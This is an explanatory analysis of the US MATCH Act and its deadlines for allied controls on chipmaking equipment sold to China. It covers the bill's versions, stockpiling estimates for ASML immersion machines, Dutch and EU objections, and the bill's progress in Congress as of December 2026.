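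American jurisdiction works best in both cases but costs the ally the most. Between months 9 and 23, the ally's company also loses sales of the 42 machines that the buyer would have bought anyway, worth about $2.5 billion at $60 million each. American law would stop the first of these sales four months before the ally had agreed to any control.

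## A legal deadline for allies: the MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress would put a time limit on talks like those that delayed the Dutch and Japanese controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments a fixed number of days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed the deadline, the United States would extend its own law to their companies' machines. Congressional negotiators included a version in the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, but the defence bill had not become law as of 9 December.

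Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gives allies 150 days. Later that month Baumgartner offered a substitute in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days and allows one extension of up to 60 days.

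### What the allies would have to control

The committee substitute calls for a countrywide control on "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that no country of concern (mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Sellers would need a licence to send this equipment anywhere in China, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. Officials would draw up the full list, but the substitute sets a minimum that includes the American control category covering ASML's NXT:1980i. The only exemption is for existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as Samsung's memory plant.

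A countrywide control would close the coverage gap that has let some Chinese companies keep buying the NXT:1980i.

The substitute also calls for a broader control on "key" factories, which include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and all plants of Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Allies would have to presume denial of licences to sell these factories anything that American law can reach, including spare parts, and require a licence for servicing. American law can reach almost everything sold to these factories, because the substitute counts any foreign machine that contains some controlled American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology.

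### The 240 days, step by step

| | As introduced, April | Committee substitute, April |
|---|---|---|
| Officials review which machines and factories to control | By day 60 | By day 90 |
| Officials tell Congress how the talks are going | By day 90 | By day 120 |
| Officials certify that allies have matched the controls, or list those that have not | By day 150 | By day 240 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
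| Latest possible deadline | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| How officials treat licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial |

Under the substitute, the Commerce and State departments would start talks with the allies on the day the bill became law. By day 90 they would finish their review of machines and factories, in coordination with the departments of Defense and Energy. On day 120 they would report to Congress on which allies had agreed to what, and which incentives might persuade the rest.

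By day 240, the Commerce Department has to publish rules that cover all American-made chokepoint equipment, and officials have to certify that every allied supplier country has put matching controls into effect. If they cannot, they must give Congress a list of the countries that have not. Commerce then has to extend American controls to exports from those countries. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict the use of American parts in them, or withdraw exemptions such as the one that excludes 33 countries from the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment. BIS would write to the chief executives of the allied toolmakers at the same time, so that none of them could claim not to have been told.

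An ally could later end the American control by matching it. This test is stricter than the one in the American rule of October 2023, because the ally must list a machine and also apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for it. If American officials decide that the ally has materially weakened its control, including through the way it handles licences, they must reimpose their own within 60 days.

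On paper this cuts the lag to zero, since American and allied controls are due on the same day. But the substitute sets no date for the extended American controls, so officials could give Congress their list on day 240 and publish the rule weeks later. An extension could also create a lag of up to 60 days, because it postpones the allies' deadline but not the one for American-made equipment. A ban on extensions that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones is meant to prevent this.

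### Could an ally meet the deadline?

The Dutch government would have to work faster than it did in 2023, when its first lithography rule took effect 329 days after the American one. That is 29 days longer than even the extended deadline would allow.

If American officials took the full 90 days of the review to settle their list, an ally would have only 150 days left to write and apply a matching rule. Drafting alone took the Dutch 114 days in 2023, so they could meet that deadline if they skipped the notice period, as they almost did in 2024. They could also start earlier on the machines on the minimum list. The original bill would have left them only 90 days after the review, too few at their 2023 pace. The longer deadline makes allies more likely to act under their own laws, but it also gives Chinese companies more time to buy.

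### The stockpiling clauses

The bill's drafters expected Chinese companies to use that time to stockpile equipment. Under the substitute, the secretary of commerce can grant an extension only if the secretaries of state, defense and energy agree. They must certify to Congress that the extension is in the interest of national security "despite the risk that countries of concern may take advantage of the delay" to stockpile more equipment. They must also certify that at least one allied government is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.

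The secretary must also send Congress a report on the "concrete and verifiable interim steps" that officials have taken to prevent stockpiling. The requirement could have some effect before day 240, because officials who expect to need an extension would want steps to report.

But the clauses apply only to an extension. Nobody has to limit Chinese purchases during the first 240 days, which are four-fifths of the longest period the substitute allows. If officials never ask for an extension, they never have to report on stockpiling. The substitute also does not define an adequate step. A request to ASML for delivery data might count, even if deliveries continued at full speed.

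In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a revised version to the House's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the 240-day and 60-day periods but no longer requires the other three secretaries to agree to an extension. It also lets officials submit the certification and the stockpiling report confidentially. Confidentiality would keep Chinese buyers from learning which purchases officials were watching, but nobody outside the government and the committees could check whether the steps had worked.

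A stronger clause would require a cap on purchases from the first day. A cap of 60 immersion machines a year, the estimate of normal demand based on dry machines, would let 39 machines through in 240 days. The Dutch government could apply it through its existing licences. Without Dutch cooperation, Washington would have to use the FDPR early, and allies would have less reason to negotiate.

### How many machines each deadline would allow

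At a steady rate, the number of immersion machines China could receive before a deadline is

machines = yearly rate × days ÷ 365

| Yearly rate | 150 days | 240 days | 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, as in 2024 and 2025 | 37 | 59 | 74 |
| 45, if the Dutch government refused half the licences | 18 | 30 | 37 |
| 130, if China got all the immersion machines ASML usually makes | 53 | 85 | 107 |

The last row is an upper limit, because ASML has other customers. The rate when the law takes effect could also be below 90, since ASML's Chinese sales were weak in the first half of 2026 before recovering.

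Dutch licensing decisions affect these numbers more than the deadline does. Refusing half the licences would stop 29 machines from reaching China over 240 days, while returning to the original 150-day deadline would stop 22. If the government refused all new licences from the first day, China would receive only the machines ASML could ship under existing licences. But the government could also protect ASML by approving every licence until the deadline, and the substitute would not prevent this.

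Only some of these 59 machines would count as stockpiling. About 20 are extra if China normally buys 60 a year, and 33 to 39 are extra if it normally buys 30 to 40 a year.

Moving the deadline from day 150 to day 240 lets 22 more machines into China, equal to about 6 percent of its current fleet. Huawei needs only about six machines to meet its 2026 target, so the extra ones would matter mainly for later growth.

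Buyers have much longer than 240 days to stockpile, because they have been able to read the bill since April 2026. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 28 August 2027, 513 days after Baumgartner introduced the bill. At 90 machines a year, China could receive about 126 in that time. More than half of those days would have passed before the bill became law, so a faster vote in Congress would have saved more time than keeping the original 150-day deadline.

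### Who decides what ASML may sell

Baumgartner says the act would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment from being sold to China. Other supporters stress the differences between American and allied rules. The think tank American Compass and two other conservative groups, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote to House leaders that China was exploiting gaps in the controls. China's purchases of the NXT:1980i support that claim. The April texts add that aligned controls would put American toolmakers on equal terms with foreign competitors, which can still make sales that the American companies have already lost.

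At present, an allied government that delays controls lets its companies keep their Chinese revenue for longer. Under the MATCH Act, the companies would lose that revenue around day 240 even if their government did nothing, so the government could only choose whether its own law or American law stopped the sales.

The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) by the Dutch technology news site IO+. The cabinet said the Netherlands would not have the law dictated to it, according to *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) by the news agency ANP. On the same day, the lower house of parliament urged Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reports.

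The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then arranged a last-minute trip to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026), by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag, describes a campaign that also involved the prime minister.

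The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objects to countries imposing export restrictions unilaterally. He said in early December that allies should agree on them through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

Supporters can reply that the bill starts with consultation, and that the Netherlands could avoid being subject to American law by adopting equivalent controls. The June version also has American officials consult allies when choosing the machines. This answers Šefčovič's objection better than the Dutch cabinet's, because Washington would still decide what counts as equivalent and would review Dutch licensing afterwards. But consultation without a deadline has a poor record, since in 2023 it led to a Dutch rule that left out the NXT:1980i.

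So the sovereignty objection describes the bill accurately, but it does not show that a voluntary agreement would work better. The Dutch government could show that by offering a countrywide control of its own, or at least by limiting licences while talks continued. Its public statements in November and December opposed the bill without proposing either.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese machines?

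ASML calls the bill a bad idea and says a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report based on DIGITIMES. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, nearly all that ASML expects to sell in China in 2026.

ASML's argument is strongest for older chips. If the Chinese factories that make them could no longer buy the NXT:1980i, they would have to buy from Aishengna, China's new maker of immersion machines, and help it find and fix its machines' faults. A less precise machine may be good enough for their products, and their orders would pay for its next model.

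But a shortage of components, many of them Japanese, is holding Aishengna back, rather than a lack of customers. The substitute would cut off those components because it treats every plant of a Chinese toolmaker as a key factory. It would therefore both raise demand for Chinese scanners and make them harder to build.

Over the five years before the act would expire, the shortage of parts will probably matter more than the extra demand. Over a longer period, ASML may well be right, since Chinese suppliers would also have more reason to develop lenses, lasers and other components. The effect would be larger if the ban on servicing worked, which is disputed. The argument is even weaker for AI chips, because advanced Chinese factories already face restrictions and have had a strong reason to seek replacements since 2022.

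### What Congress had done by 9 December

News reports in early December differed on whether the MATCH Act would reach a vote in 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two AI chip bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But on 8 December, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027.

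Later that day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It includes the MATCH Act, as Reuters confirmed in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to the Swedish news summary *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

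McGuire, the former White House official, told Reuters that the negotiators had softened the original bill, but that it would still require a ban on the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today. Techkoll reports that the bill also still presses allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese factories. Neither report gives the new deadline or the terms of any extension, so the 240 and 60 days are certain only for the April substitute and the June amendment. At a rate of 90 machines a year, each 20 days added to or cut from the deadline would change the total by about five machines.

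ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that even if Congress passes the act, the Trump administration may not carry it out, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). The April substitute would make delay easy, since it sets no date for the extended controls and exempts them from the usual court review of agency decisions. If the administration let a deadline pass, Chinese buyers could stockpile more than they would with no deadline, because they would expect a ban and could still place orders.
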